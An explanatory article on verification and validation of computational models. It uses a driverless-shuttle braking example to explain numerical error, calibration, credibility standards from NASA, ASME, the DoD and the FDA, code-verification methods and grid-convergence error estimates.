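# Verification, validation and how far to trust a model of the environment

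## What verification and validation each show

Engineers and scientists make two checks before they rely on a computer model. Verification shows whether the computer has solved the model's equations correctly. Validation compares the model with measurements to show whether it represents reality accurately enough for its intended use. Both matter most where nobody can test the real thing and decisions have to rest on calculation. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives as examples the failure of a nuclear plant's containment building and a fire spreading through a high-rise office block.

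### From the road to the computed result

Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle wants to know how much clear road it needs to brake to a stop from 10 m/s (36 km/h). The model's *intended use* consists of that question, the conditions it covers and the decision that depends on it. The *quantity of interest* is the output that the decision depends on, here the stopping distance.

An engineer assumes that the brakes slow the shuttle at a constant 5 m/s². From 10 m/s, the stopping distance v²/2a is then 100/10, or 10 m. This equation is a mathematical model that uses only speed and deceleration, and leaves out the real shuttle's tyres, brake pads and passengers. A program implements the model and computes the result shown on the operator's screen. Verification checks the steps from the equations to the result, and validation compares the result with reality.

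A simulator rarely uses the formula, which works only for constant deceleration. Instead, it calculates the shuttle's motion in short time steps. Suppose the programmer chooses steps of 0.2 s and keeps the speed constant within each step at its starting value. The shuttle should be slowing during the step, so the program moves it slightly too far each time, and the answer comes out at 11 m. The extra metre is *numerical error*, the difference between the computed result and the exact solution of the model's equations. This is a verification failure, which the engineer can find by calculation alone.

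A validation failure would occur if the real brakes engaged a tenth of a second after the command. The shuttle would travel 1 m at full speed before it started to slow, and it would stop after 11 m. The equation omits this delay, so even an exact solution gives 10 m.

If both faults occur together, their errors cancel. The program gives 11 m and the tape measure on the track reads 11 m, so the model appears correct. Tests at other speeds would not help much, because both errors grow in proportion to speed. At 5 m/s, for example, the program and the track agree again, at 3 m. The disagreement appears only when somebody runs the program with a finer time step. Oberkampf and colleagues warn of this kind of cancellation, so they treat verification as the first step of validation. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, goes further and wants the code fully verified before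 anyone compares it with an experiment.

In *Simulation Verification and Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf write the total error of a simulation as a sum of four differences, which makes the cancellation easy to see. Their "ideal computer" is an imaginary machine with unlimited speed and memory.

| Difference | Where the error comes from | Check that addresses it | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed result minus ideal computer's result | Time steps, rounding | Verification | 11 − 10 = +1 m |
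| Ideal computer's result minus exact solution of the model | Programming mistakes, faulty algorithms | Verification | 10 − 10 = 0 m |
| Exact solution of the model minus measurement | Wrong or missing physics | Validation | 10 − 11 = −1 m |
| Measurement minus true value | Instruments, test procedure | Control of the experiment | 11 − 11 = 0 m |

The errors sum to zero, but the simulation is still wrong in two places. Outside a toy example, analysts have to estimate each entry in the last column because nobody has the ideal computer or knows the true value.

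A bad result may also be the fault of whoever applied the model. Roache gives the example of a code for incompressible flow, in which the density of the air stays constant. If a user applies it to a re-entry vehicle at twenty times the speed of sound, the answer will be absurd, though the code may have solved its equations perfectly. He concludes that an analyst can validate a calculation, or a range of calculations, made with a code, but not the code itself.

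### Fitting a model to data

The engineer who measures 11 m on the track but calculates 10 m from the equation can make the two agree by lowering the assumed deceleration from 5 to about 4.55 m/s². This is *calibration*, the adjustment of a model's parameters to fit data. Calibration is legitimate, but the resulting agreement is not evidence for the model, because the engineer chose the deceleration to produce it.

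In a test at another speed, 5 m/s, the calibrated equation gives a stopping distance of 2.75 m, but the shuttle with its late brakes takes 3 m. A delay adds distance in proportion to speed, whereas a weaker brake adds it in proportion to the square of speed, so no single value of the deceleration will fit both tests. The *model discrepancy* is the difference that remains between reality and the exact solution of the model once the parameters have their best values.

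Roache (2008) states in *Validation* that calibration is not validation, which begins only when the analyst compares the calibrated model with data that played no part in the tuning. But Oberkampf and colleagues observe that engineers who study vibrating structures routinely tune the stiffness of poorly understood joints to match tests, and call this "model validation". They accept that the tuning works well but object to the name. In his earlier paper, Roache sensibly suggests that tuning deserves its bad reputation when every new data set requires a new round of it. Parameter values that work across many cases deserve some trust.

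### How the definitions settled

Early simulation builders used "verification" and "validation" almost interchangeably. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, describe a 1966 textbook in which the seventh step is "Validation" but the chapter on that step is titled "The Problem of Verification". They think a 1968 paper by Fishman and Kiviat was perhaps the first to separate the terms clearly.

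In *Terminology for model credibility* (1979), the Technical Committee on Model Credibility of the Society for Computer Simulation (SCS) formally separated verification from validation. The paper distinguishes reality, a "conceptual model" (the equations or verbal description) and a "computerized model" (the program). Verification substantiates that the program represents the conceptual model within stated limits of accuracy. Validation substantiates that the program, under the conditions tested, is accurate enough for its intended application. The committee also defined qualification, which judges whether the conceptual model is adequate, but that term never became as common. The definitions of verification and validation both include limits, which matters in the later dispute over whether validation is possible at all.

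Most engineers now learn the later slogan that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". Roache credits it to the software engineer Barry Boehm and the fluid dynamicist Frederick Blottner. *Verification and Validation*, from NAFEMS, the international association for engineering simulation, still uses nearly the same words.

In 1994 the US Department of Defense defined validation as the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world from the perspective of the model's intended uses. Its definition of verification covered the match between the program and the developer's description, but did not make clear that the numerical solution also had to be accurate. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), whose members solve differential equations in their work, made this explicit in 1998 by adding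 the words "and the solution to the model". *CFD Validation Experiments*, a conference paper on computational fluid dynamics (CFD), reports that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses the same definition of validation as the other two bodies, and that the phrase "intended uses" remains somewhat controversial.

### Verification as proof

Software engineers and computer scientists define verification differently from people who build simulations, and the two groups often work on the same project. Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, compare the simulation definitions with those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Under the IEEE definitions, verification means checking that the product of each phase of software development meets the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation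 means testing whether the program meets specific requirements. Neither definition requires accuracy. If the requirements don't address the real world, a program can pass both checks and still describe that world badly.

Computer scientists also use "verification" in a stricter sense. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or controller meets a specification under stated assumptions. For the shuttle, the proof might show that the controller always brakes early enough to stop short of an obstacle if the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 m/s². That assumption about the brakes is part of an environment model, a description of the surroundings and how they respond, and the proof gives no evidence that the assumption is true.

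Simulation analysts cannot offer a theorem like those of formal verification. Oberkampf and colleagues argue that proving a physics code correct would require showing that its algorithms approximate the equations and converge to the right solution in every circumstance of use, and they doubt that such proofs will ever exist. In practice, then, a code counts as verified if no one has proved it wrong. They dislike that standard because a team that ran no tests would meet it, so they ask analysts to actively accumulate test evidence. A "verified" braking simulator has therefore passed many tests against known solutions, while a formally verified braking controller has had a theorem proved about it, but neither result establishes how the brakes will behave on a particular day.

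### The objection from open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) denied that anyone can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, published in *Science*. They were concerned with public decisions, above all about the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where scientists were using groundwater models to argue about long-term safety.

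They argue that verifying a statement means establishing its truth, which is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the premises can affect the outcome. Proofs in logic and mathematics meet this condition, but a groundwater model does not, because the modeller never knows how easily water passes through the rock at every point, the equations average away the structure of individual pores, and the measurements rest on assumptions about instruments and chemistry. When a prediction fails, the modeller may be unable to tell whether the main theory or one of these auxiliary assumptions is wrong. A successful prediction is no easier to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel.

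"If the model is right, the shuttle will stop in 11 m; it stops in 11 m; so the model is right" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, as in the earlier example of the late brakes and coarse time steps.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that a generic code with no detectable flaws might be called "valid". They reject the claim that a model applied to a particular site has been shown to reflect the real world, which is roughly how the US Department of Energy had defined validation. They also criticize hydrologists who calibrate a model on one part of their data and "verify" it on the other. The model usually fits the second part poorly, so the modeller tunes it again and the supposed test becomes more calibration, a result they call "forced empirical adequacy".

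They also cite a review of five follow-up studies of groundwater predictions, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Five studies from one field is a small sample, but the errors had ordinary causes: a wrong conception of the system, unforeseen changes, and calibration data from too short a period.

They would keep *confirmation*, which comes in degrees. The more numerous and varied the successful comparisons, the more probable it is that the idea behind the model is sound. They would have modellers call a fit excellent, good, fair or poor instead of calling models validated.

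### The engineers' reply and its price

In his 1998 paper, Roache accuses the three of having no intuitive concept of error tolerance or range of applicability, and dismisses their argument as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing". But he has a fair point that "verify" and "validate" are technical terms whose meaning is set by convention, so engineers can use them without claiming that a model is true.

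Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, makes the same case. He defines validating a model as showing that it performs well enough for its purpose, according to requirements set beforehand. This is a yes-or-no question that people can settle if they state the requirements, but he finds that failure to state them is the most common problem with ecological models. For example, if a shuttle model must predict stopping distance to within half a metre, on one road and over one range of speeds, tests can show whether it does.

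Rykiel concedes that such a test cannot show that a model's theory is correct, since a model can predict well even if its mechanism is wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues agree that nobody can prove a model of physics correct, and that verification and validation assess only the specific cases tested. To them, a record of successful comparisons describes only past cases. Any claim about a new case is an inference from that record, and its strength depends on how well people understand the physics.

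The two sides therefore disagree less in substance than their language suggests. The objection matters little for the shuttle model, because the operator can stop the shuttle on the actual road as often as anyone likes. It applies almost fully to a waste repository, where the period of interest is far longer than any test. Oreskes and colleagues are also right to worry about how the public understands the word "validated", and a convention among engineers does not remove that worry.

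Engineers also disagree about whether adequacy is part of validation. Roache's 2008 paper identifies three disputes over the standard definition (whether it includes a pass mark, requires experimental data or needs an intended use), which together allow eight readings. In his reading, validation requires experimental data but includes neither a pass mark nor a specific use. He reasons that agreement within five per cent on a pressure may suffice for one project but not another, so the analyst should report the difference and leave its acceptability to a later step such as accreditation, an authority's formal decision that a model may serve a stated purpose. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) similarly interprets ASME's standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer to mean that validation assesses the model error, whether or not that error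 meets anyone's requirements.

The Department of Defense community, by contrast, takes validation to include adequacy for the application. That broader sense is more useful to someone deciding whether to run the shuttle, as long as the analyst reports the measured difference separately so that the next user, with a shorter stretch of clear road, can judge it again. It leaves open who decides what counts as accurate enough, a question that Oreskes and colleagues press in their notes and that no comparison with data can answer.

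## Setting the model's use and the evidence required

In most regulated engineering, the organisation that will act on a model's results decides how accurate the model must be and writes the requirement down before anyone compares the model with data. A complete requirement states the intended use, the accuracy needed for that use, and the *acceptance criteria*, which are the results the model must achieve before the organisation will rely on it.

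### Why the criteria come before the tests

People who see a model's results before setting a criterion for them can usually find a reason to accept them. *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) reports that when engineers try to validate a model of a complicated industrial flow, the calculation often disagrees with the measurements, and the analysts then retune the model's parameters, change its assumptions, or blame the experimenters for bad data or for measuring the wrong things. Any of these responses may be right, but analysts who can choose among them after seeing the disagreement will nearly always end up with agreement. If the criterion is written down beforehand, they can still retune the model, but the failed comparison is on record and the retuned model has a fixed test to pass.

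A criterion chosen afterwards also tends to make the model look good. An engineer who predicted that the shuttle would stop in 10 m and then measured 11 m could report an error of 9 per cent, which sounds respectable. That percentage is of little use to the operator, because if an obstacle stood 10.5 m away, the model would have predicted a safe stop and the shuttle would have hit it.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the agency's response to the Columbia accident, shows how an organisation can document a model's use and the evidence required. A project records the intended use: which parts of the real system the model includes, what the model does, the range of conditions over which the team plans to validate it, the results it should produce and the decisions that depend on them. The project separately records the acceptance criteria for verification,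 validation, uncertainty and sensitivity (how strongly the result responds to changes in the inputs).

When development ends, the team lists the model's permissible uses, which may be narrower than the intended use if some tests went badly. Anyone who later wants to run the model must compare the proposed use with that list. If an analyst uses the model outside the list, the results must carry a warning that states which limit the analyst exceeded, by how much, and with what consequences.

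In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) recommends settling the intended use as early as possible, because developers build the model to fit that use. NASA had tried the standard on four projects, including models of the Orion capsule's water landing and of a Mars lander's powered descent. One lesson was that teams should define accuracy requirements so that they can validate critical models properly.

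### A use statement for the shuttle

Suppose the operator wants to run the shuttle at 10 m/s on a route where it always has at least 11.5 m of clear road. The use statement could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the shuttle stop within 11.5 m from 10 m/s on a dry road? |
| Quantity of interest | Distance from the brake command to standstill |
| Conditions covered | Dry road, starting speed of 10 m/s |
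| Conditions not covered | Wet or icy roads, higher speeds |
| Decision | Whether to run at 10 m/s with 11.5 m of clear road |
| Accuracy needed | Total error below 0.5 m, if the stopping distance is about 11 m |

The wording of the quantity of interest can change whether an equation passes. Because the brakes engage late, a test crew that measured from the moment the brakes took hold would record 10 m instead of 11 m, and the equation that omits the delay would pass.

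The required accuracy depends on the margin between the shuttle's stopping distance and the distance available. The shuttle stops in about 11 m and has 11.5 m available, so an error of half a metre could change the decision. If it stopped in 8 m, an error of 3 m would not. The engineer therefore needs a rough estimate of the stopping distance before setting the accuracy requirement, and has to revise the requirement if that estimate proves poor.

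The half-metre tolerance also has to cover numerical error, model discrepancy and variation from one stop to the next, all added together. The team should divide it up beforehand, since otherwise each specialist may assume that the whole half metre is available. The simulation with 0.2 s time steps has a numerical error of 1 m, which already exceeds the tolerance, so the team can reject it without a track test.

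"A dry road" leaves other conditions unspecified, such as a downhill slope or a full load of passengers. If the operator doesn't specify them, the tests will cover whatever slope and load were present that day.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

The amount of evidence a model needs depends on the consequences of its being wrong. ASME built its V&V 40 standard for medical devices on this principle. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues explain that companies had relied on their own modelling practices, and that a lack of agreement on how much validation evidence a model needed had held back the acceptance of models, particularly by regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ASME therefore developed a common method with device companies and software suppliers. Knudsen describes its aim as making a model's credibility proportionate to the risk of the decision it supports.

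ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the method to a tibial tray, the plate that a surgeon fixes to the top of the shin bone in a knee replacement. Manufacturers test these trays for fatigue by loading them repeatedly in a machine. A tray comes in several sizes, and a model of the test can identify the size most likely to break, so the laboratory only has to test that one.

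For such a tray, the *question of interest* would be which size to test. The manufacturer has to answer it with or without a model. The *context of use* states what the model contributes to the answer. Here the model would calculate the peak stress in each size under the test load, and the manufacturer would send the size with the highest stress to the laboratory.

*Model influence* is the weight the model carries in the decision compared with other evidence. Here it is fairly high. The physical test shows whether the chosen tray survives, but unless the manufacturer has older results for similar trays, only the model shows that the manufacturer chose the right size. The *consequence* of a wrong choice could be that a weaker size goes on sale untested and breaks inside a patient, who then needs a second operation. Influence and consequence together make up the *model risk*. In *Stage 3* of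 its guide to the same kind of assessment, CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, uses the model risk to set the credibility a model needs and the scope of its verification and validation.

The manufacturer then sets *credibility goals* for verification, validation and applicability. Applicability is how closely the validation tests resemble the context of use. Suppose the model gives a peak stress of 400 megapascals (MPa) in one size and 380 MPa in the next. Errors of 10 MPa in opposite directions would make the two stresses equal, so the errors must differ by less than 20 MPa to preserve the ranking. An error that raised every stress by 50 MPa would be harmless, because the order of the sizes would not change. The manufacturer should therefore measure strains on at least two sizes, since close agreement on a single size would show little about the ranking.

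The goals would be different if the manufacturer wanted to use the model instead of the physical test to show that the tray is strong enough. The 50 MPa error would then matter a great deal, and the model would have far more influence, because no test would follow to catch a mistake. The same code and equations would need much stronger evidence.

Once the team has gathered the evidence, someone has to judge whether it meets the goals. If it does not, the team can do more development or validation, as CMAC's Stage 7 recommends, or change the context of use. For example, the manufacturer could test the two most highly stressed sizes instead of one, which would reduce the model's influence and lower the goals. This is reasonable if the extra test replaces what the model was supposed to supply. Rewording the context of use after a failed comparison, with no new evidence, would defeat the purpose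 of writing it down first.

According to an article from NAFEMS, the V&V 40 committee thought that each organisation should be responsible for determining and communicating risk. This suits a field with very different devices, but the company that rates the risk also saves money if the rating is low. A regulator who reviews the submission can challenge the rating, but a company that uses the method only for internal decisions has to find someone else to do so.

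### The FDA's draft for AI models

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes much the same method for AI models used in drug submissions to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the guidance applies to laboratory and clinical studies, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It excludes drug discovery, as well as efficiency tools that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

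According to a summary of the draft by Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, a company would follow seven steps, based on model risk, to establish the credibility of an AI model's output for a specific context of use. The company would define the question, define the context of use, rate the model risk, plan the evidence, carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate. Like acceptance criteria set in advance, the record of departures lets a reviewer see whether the company changed its test along the way.

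AI models add some difficulties that a stress calculation does not have. The law firm Sterne Kessler lists biased datasets, opaque models and performance drift among the problems the draft addresses. Drift means a model's accuracy changes over time, for instance because the patients change, so a comparison that satisfied the criteria one year may not hold the next.

NASA applies its own standard to AI models that predict how a real system will behave. Its handbook calls for validation data that are independent of the training data. It also calls for training data that include abnormal conditions and are not "too clean", so that the model is prepared for noisy inputs. NASA also notes that developers of "open" AI models often publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) but not its training data. An analyst who cannot see the training data cannot show that the validation data are independent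 of them, so the validation may partly test what the model memorized during training.

The FDA's proposal is not binding. The FDA still marked it "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called it a draft in June 2026. Even a final version would contain only recommendations.

### Three ways to grade the evidence

V&V 40 lets each company set its own goals. NASA, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Department of Defense (DoD) have more uniform ways of reporting how good the evidence is.

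A NASA project first places the model on a five-by-five grid of consequence and influence. A braking failure could kill someone, so the shuttle model would get the highest consequence level. If the operator had no track tests and no other information, the model's influence would be "controlling", the highest level, putting it in the red zone, where NASA expects full compliance with the standard. Some test data from the real shuttle on its real route would reduce the influence to "minor" and move the model to the yellow zone. There, project managers and the Technical Authority, an engineering official independent of the project, decide together how much of the standard to apply.

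The team then scores eleven factors from 0 to 4, and NASA gives no partial credit. Five factors concern the model's development, including verification and validation, and six concern a particular use of it, including the quality of the inputs and the treatment of uncertainty. On the validation factor, 0 means insufficient evidence and 1 means the equations suit the problem. Level 2 requires agreement with data from a similar system, such as another make of shuttle. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system in a representative environment, such as a test track. Level 4 requires agreement with the real system in its actual operating environment, over the full range of operation and for every output.

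NASA sets no minimum levels in the current revision of its standard, although the NAFEMS article claims that the standard prescribes a required level for each activity at each level of risk. The project chooses its own thresholds, the Technical Authority approves them, and the team reports any gap between threshold and score to the decision-makers. The standard is binding only on projects whose directives cite it.

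Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, in which users score six elements from 0 to 3: geometric fidelity, physics fidelity, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty analysis. Level 0 means little or no assessment, with reliance on personal judgement, and level 3 means formal assessment with independent review. The NAFEMS article objects that the maturity model does not link these levels to how a model can support a decision. A team can use the scores to track its progress from year to year, but a manager cannot tell from them whether a 2 is enough.

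DoD Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) requires any model that supports DoD decisions to be accredited for a specific purpose. An accreditation authority, either a person or an organisation, gives this approval. A separate validation authority determines whether the model represents the real world accurately enough for that purpose. DoD assigns the validation role by expertise. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on how models represent foreign forces, and each military department does so for its own forces.

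The accreditation record lists the exact version of the model, its intended use, the criteria, the evidence, the limitations and the authority who made the decision. DoD also recommends assessing a model's maturity from its history of use and past accreditations, but only as a supplement to documented verification and validation.

DoD is stricter about models that support weapons testing under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. Under an undated DOT&E guide, the test agency sets the acceptability criteria and assesses the model itself. DOT&E must agree to the accreditation plan before the agency carries it out, so the agency cannot write the plan around results it already has.

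| | NASA | Sandia's maturity model | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Eleven factors, 0 to 4 | Six elements, 0 to 3 | No required score |
| Who signs | Technical Authority approves the project's criteria | No one specified | Accreditation authority |
| Link to the decision | Thresholds chosen by the project | None built in | Approval for one specific use |

The DoD process makes it easiest to find out who accepted a model and for what purpose, but it is weak on statistics. In 2003 Oberkampf and colleagues quoted a complaint that a statistical perspective was almost entirely missing from the department's directives on validation. The current instruction covers uncertainty quantification, but as supplementary information, so an authority could still accredit a model without a numerical estimate of its uncertainty.

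### Whether scores measure effort or accuracy

ESRD, a company that sells simulation software, criticizes the NASA and ASME standards for basing credibility on evidence that a team carried out the appropriate activities. It argues that a decision-maker needs to know how accurate the prediction is. A model could comply fully with both and still lack an error estimate for the quantity the decision depends on.

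The NASA standard partly supports this objection. A team has to report the uncertainty in its results, but it can meet this requirement by stating clearly that no estimate is available. Several factors, such as technical review and management of the development process, concern how people worked, and a well-managed team can still build an inaccurate model.

The objection goes too far when it comes to validation, however. A model cannot reach level 2 or above on that factor unless its results agree with measurements, or with a more detailed model that has itself reached that level, and the project has to define beforehand what counts as agreement. A high score is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but how much depends on the criterion. NASA requires at least that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements overlap. Suppose a shuttle model predicts a stopping distance between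 8 and 12 m, and the track tests give 10.5 to 11.5 m. The ranges overlap, but the prediction is too vague to show whether the shuttle will stop within 11.5 m. A vaguer model would pass more easily, so the acceptance criteria should also limit the width of the predicted range.

An error figure is also incomplete without the scores. An error of a few centimetres means little if the engineer tuned the model to the same stops, or if the tests used a different vehicle. The factors for data, inputs and similarity to past uses help a decision-maker judge whether an error that was small in the tests is likely to be small on the route.

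For the same reason, NASA advises against combining the factors into one number. A model that scores 4 for verification and 1 for validation has the same average, 2.5, as a model that scores 2 and 3, so an operator who saw only the average could not tell them apart. Engineers have solved the first model's equations very carefully but have no adequate comparison with a real vehicle, while they have matched the second model's important outputs to measurements on the shuttle itself.

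## Checking the code and the numerical error

The shuttle simulation's numerical error of 1 m is easy to see because the braking equation has an exact answer. Most models engineers care about have no known exact answer, so they need other ways to find out whether a program solves its equations and how far a particular result is from the exact solution.

*Code verification* means looking for mistakes in the program and its algorithms, and *solution verification* means estimating the numerical error in a particular run. Roy (2004) explains in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that analysts generally verify a code once for each set of options, but have to estimate the numerical error again for every run that differs significantly from earlier ones. Code verification comes first, because an error estimate means little if the program contains mistakes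 that affect the error.

### The rate at which errors shrink

When a solver works in small steps, its error should shrink as the steps do. For a small enough step h, the error is roughly C × hᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the *order of accuracy*. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. Mathematicians can usually derive the theoretical order from the algorithm. The analyst then measures the observed order from the program's output. If the exact solution is known, two runs are enough:

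p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

Here E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the fine and coarse runs, and r is the ratio of their step sizes.

Roy recommends this comparison of observed and theoretical order as the acceptance test for a code, because it is the hardest test to pass. The weakest test is to ask an expert whether the output looks right. Suppose a bug in the shuttle program moves the vehicle 1 per cent too far in every step. With 0.05 s steps, the program gives 10.35 m instead of 10.25 m, and no expert would object. But as the steps get finer, the answer approaches 10.1 m instead of 10 m, so the error stops shrinking and the observed order falls towards zero.

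### Manufactured solutions

The order test needs an exact solution, and the few that exist for complicated equations tend to be too simple. Roy's example is the flow between two parallel plates, one of them moving. The speed changes linearly across the gap, so the term for viscous diffusion, a second derivative, is zero everywhere. A program could get that term badly wrong and still match the exact solution.

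The *method of manufactured solutions* avoids this problem by working backwards. The analyst picks a solution and then changes the equations so that it satisfies them. Roy divides the procedure into six steps, which for the shuttle could go like this:

1. Write down the equations. The speed v obeys dv/dt = −5, and the distance x obeys dx/dt = v.
2. Choose a solution, say v = 10e⁻ᵗ, which makes the distance x = 10(1 − e⁻ᵗ). No real shuttle brakes like this, but the test concerns only the mathematics.
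3. Put the solution into the equations and see what is left over. The chosen speed changes at a rate of −10e⁻ᵗ instead of −5, so the analyst adds a source term, 5 − 10e⁻ᵗ, to the right-hand side of the first equation.
4. Solve the altered equations with several step sizes. Over the first second, steps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 s give 6.662, 6.472 and 6.392 m.
5. Calculate the errors. The exact distance is 6.321 m, so they are 0.341, 0.151 and 0.071 m.
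6. Compare the orders. The first pair of errors gives an observed order of 1.18 and the second pair 1.09. The values are approaching the theoretical order of 1, as they should.

The chosen solution should be smooth, and every derivative in the equations should be non-zero so that the test exercises every term. Roy reports a test of two fluid-flow codes, Premo and Wind, on five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Premo's observed order settled at the theoretical value of 2. Wind's appeared to settle slightly above 2, but Roy thought a finer grid was needed to be sure.

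Passing the test checks only the options that the analyst switched on. The method also requires access to the code, since somebody has to add the source term. Roy described using it on solutions with sudden jumps, such as shock waves, as an open research problem.

Oberkampf and Trucano rank manufactured solutions above every other kind of benchmark for testing codes, but found in 2007 that few people used or understood them. The commercial structural codes ANSYS and ABAQUS had about 270 well-documented test cases. Most were designed to show that the answers were good enough for engineering, whereas Oberkampf and Trucano wanted tests that measured the numerical error precisely.

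### Nine programs and one set of data

An experiment from the early 1990s gives some idea of what ordinary testing can miss. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine commercial packages, written independently by competing companies, for processing seismic data, the underground echoes that geologists use to look for oil and gas. They chose 14 processing steps with published mathematics, fixed every setting in a 46-page document, and compared the outputs after each step (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*).

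After the first step, which did little more than read the data from tape, the packages agreed to about 0.001 per cent. The spread was around 8 per cent by the fourth comparison and around 100 per cent by the time a geologist would interpret the data. Disagreement grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of the original paper, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). Hatton's later *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* says that agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one or two, while geologists need three to position a well reliably.

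Programming faults explain the discrepancies between packages. Some outputs were shifted by one or two time samples, a classic sign of a miscounted array index. Hatton and Roberts also reported several discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Differences between computers are not the explanation, because a single package run on different machines had agreed to four figures. All the companies had quality systems and written testing policies.

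The experiment measured only disagreement between results, though, because nobody knew the right answer. Its code is also more than thirty years old. Hatton argued around 2011 that the software and testing had changed little, but he did not repeat the comparison.

Disagreement between two codes on a well-specified problem is much stronger evidence of a fault than agreement is of correctness. Roy advises caution in treating agreement as verification, because new codes often reuse algorithms from old ones, along with their errors. Hatton points to experiments in which even independently written programs failed together.

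### Estimating the error in one run

Even a program without bugs produces numerical error. *Round-off error* comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits. *Iterative error* arises when a solver improves an answer in repeated passes and stops before the answer has fully converged. *Discretization error*, usually the largest, comes from dividing time or space into finite steps.

To judge iterative error, analysts often look at the *residual*, which is what is left over when they put the current answer back into the solver's equations. Roy notes in *Verification* that the residual does not give the error in the quantity of interest, so analysts have to find out how the two are related. In his example of flow through a packed bed of small spheres, the residuals had to fall to about a millionth of their starting values to reduce the error in the pressure gradient to 0.01 per cent.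 Before estimating discretization error, analysts should reduce iterative and round-off error to about a hundredth of its size.

They can then run the model with three step sizes, each larger than the last by the same ratio r. If f₁ is the result with the finest steps, f₂ the next and f₃ the coarsest, the observed order is:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

The shuttle solver gives 11.0, 10.5 and 10.25 m with steps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 s. The differences are 0.5 and 0.25 m, so their ratio is 2. The refinement ratio r is also 2, so the observed order is 1, which matches the theory.

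*Richardson extrapolation* uses the trend to estimate the result with infinitely small steps:

f ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1)

For the shuttle, this is 10.25 − 0.25/1, or 10.0 m. Lewis Fry Richardson used the method in 1910 to improve his hand-calculated estimates of the stresses in a masonry dam.

The extrapolated value is itself an estimate, and the true error is as likely to be larger than the estimated error as smaller. In 1994 Roache therefore proposed the *Grid Convergence Index* (GCI), which turns the estimate into an error band by multiplying it by a safety factor Fs:

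GCI = Fs × |(f₂ − f₁)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

Roache recommends a safety factor of 1.25 if three runs show that the observed order matches the theoretical one. The index for the shuttle is then 3.05 per cent of 10.25 m, or about 0.31 m. With only the two finer runs, the engineer would have had to assume the order. Roache recommends a factor of 3 in that case, which would widen the band to 0.75 m.

Roy cites two studies, one of which used at least sixteen grids per case, where the factor of 1.25 worked well on a range of fluid-flow problems. But in 2004 researchers still disagreed about which factor would give 95 per cent confidence.

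A band of 0.31 m is more than half of the operator's half-metre tolerance. The calculation takes almost no computing time, so the engineer should halve the step again, which brings the band down to about 0.16 m. In a three-dimensional simulation, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells by eight, and analysts often don't have the computing power for that.

Some researchers skip the formula and report the plain difference between two runs as the error, which can be misleading. In Roy's examples, a difference of 5 per cent means an error of about 0.7 per cent for a third-order method with a refinement ratio of 2, but about 9 per cent for a first-order method with a ratio of 1.5.

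### When the estimate fails

These formulas assume that the solution is smooth, that the analyst has refined the steps uniformly, and that the steps are small enough for the C × hᵖ term to dominate the error. Steps this small are in the *asymptotic range*.

The shuttle model leaves that range if the engineer adds the 0.1 s brake delay. If the solver checks only at the start of each step whether the brakes have engaged, then with 0.2 s steps it starts braking the shuttle 0.1 s too late.

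| Time step | Distance without brake delay | Distance with brake delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 11.0 m | 13.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 10.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 0.05 s | 10.25 m | 11.25 m |
| Exact solution | 10.0 m | 11.0 m |

With the delay, the three runs give an observed order of about 2.6, which is not credible for a first-order method. Using it anyway would give a GCI of only 0.06 m and a band from 11.19 to 11.31 m, which does not contain the exact answer. A further run with 0.025 s steps gives 11.125 m, and the three finest runs then have an observed order of 1.

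An observed order far above or below the theoretical one is a warning sign. If the results rise and then fall as the steps get finer, the formula for the observed order involves the logarithm of a negative number, so it gives no value. Roy warns that far outside the asymptotic range, no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, contractors were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord when a wall failed. The base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the total loss was about $700 million.

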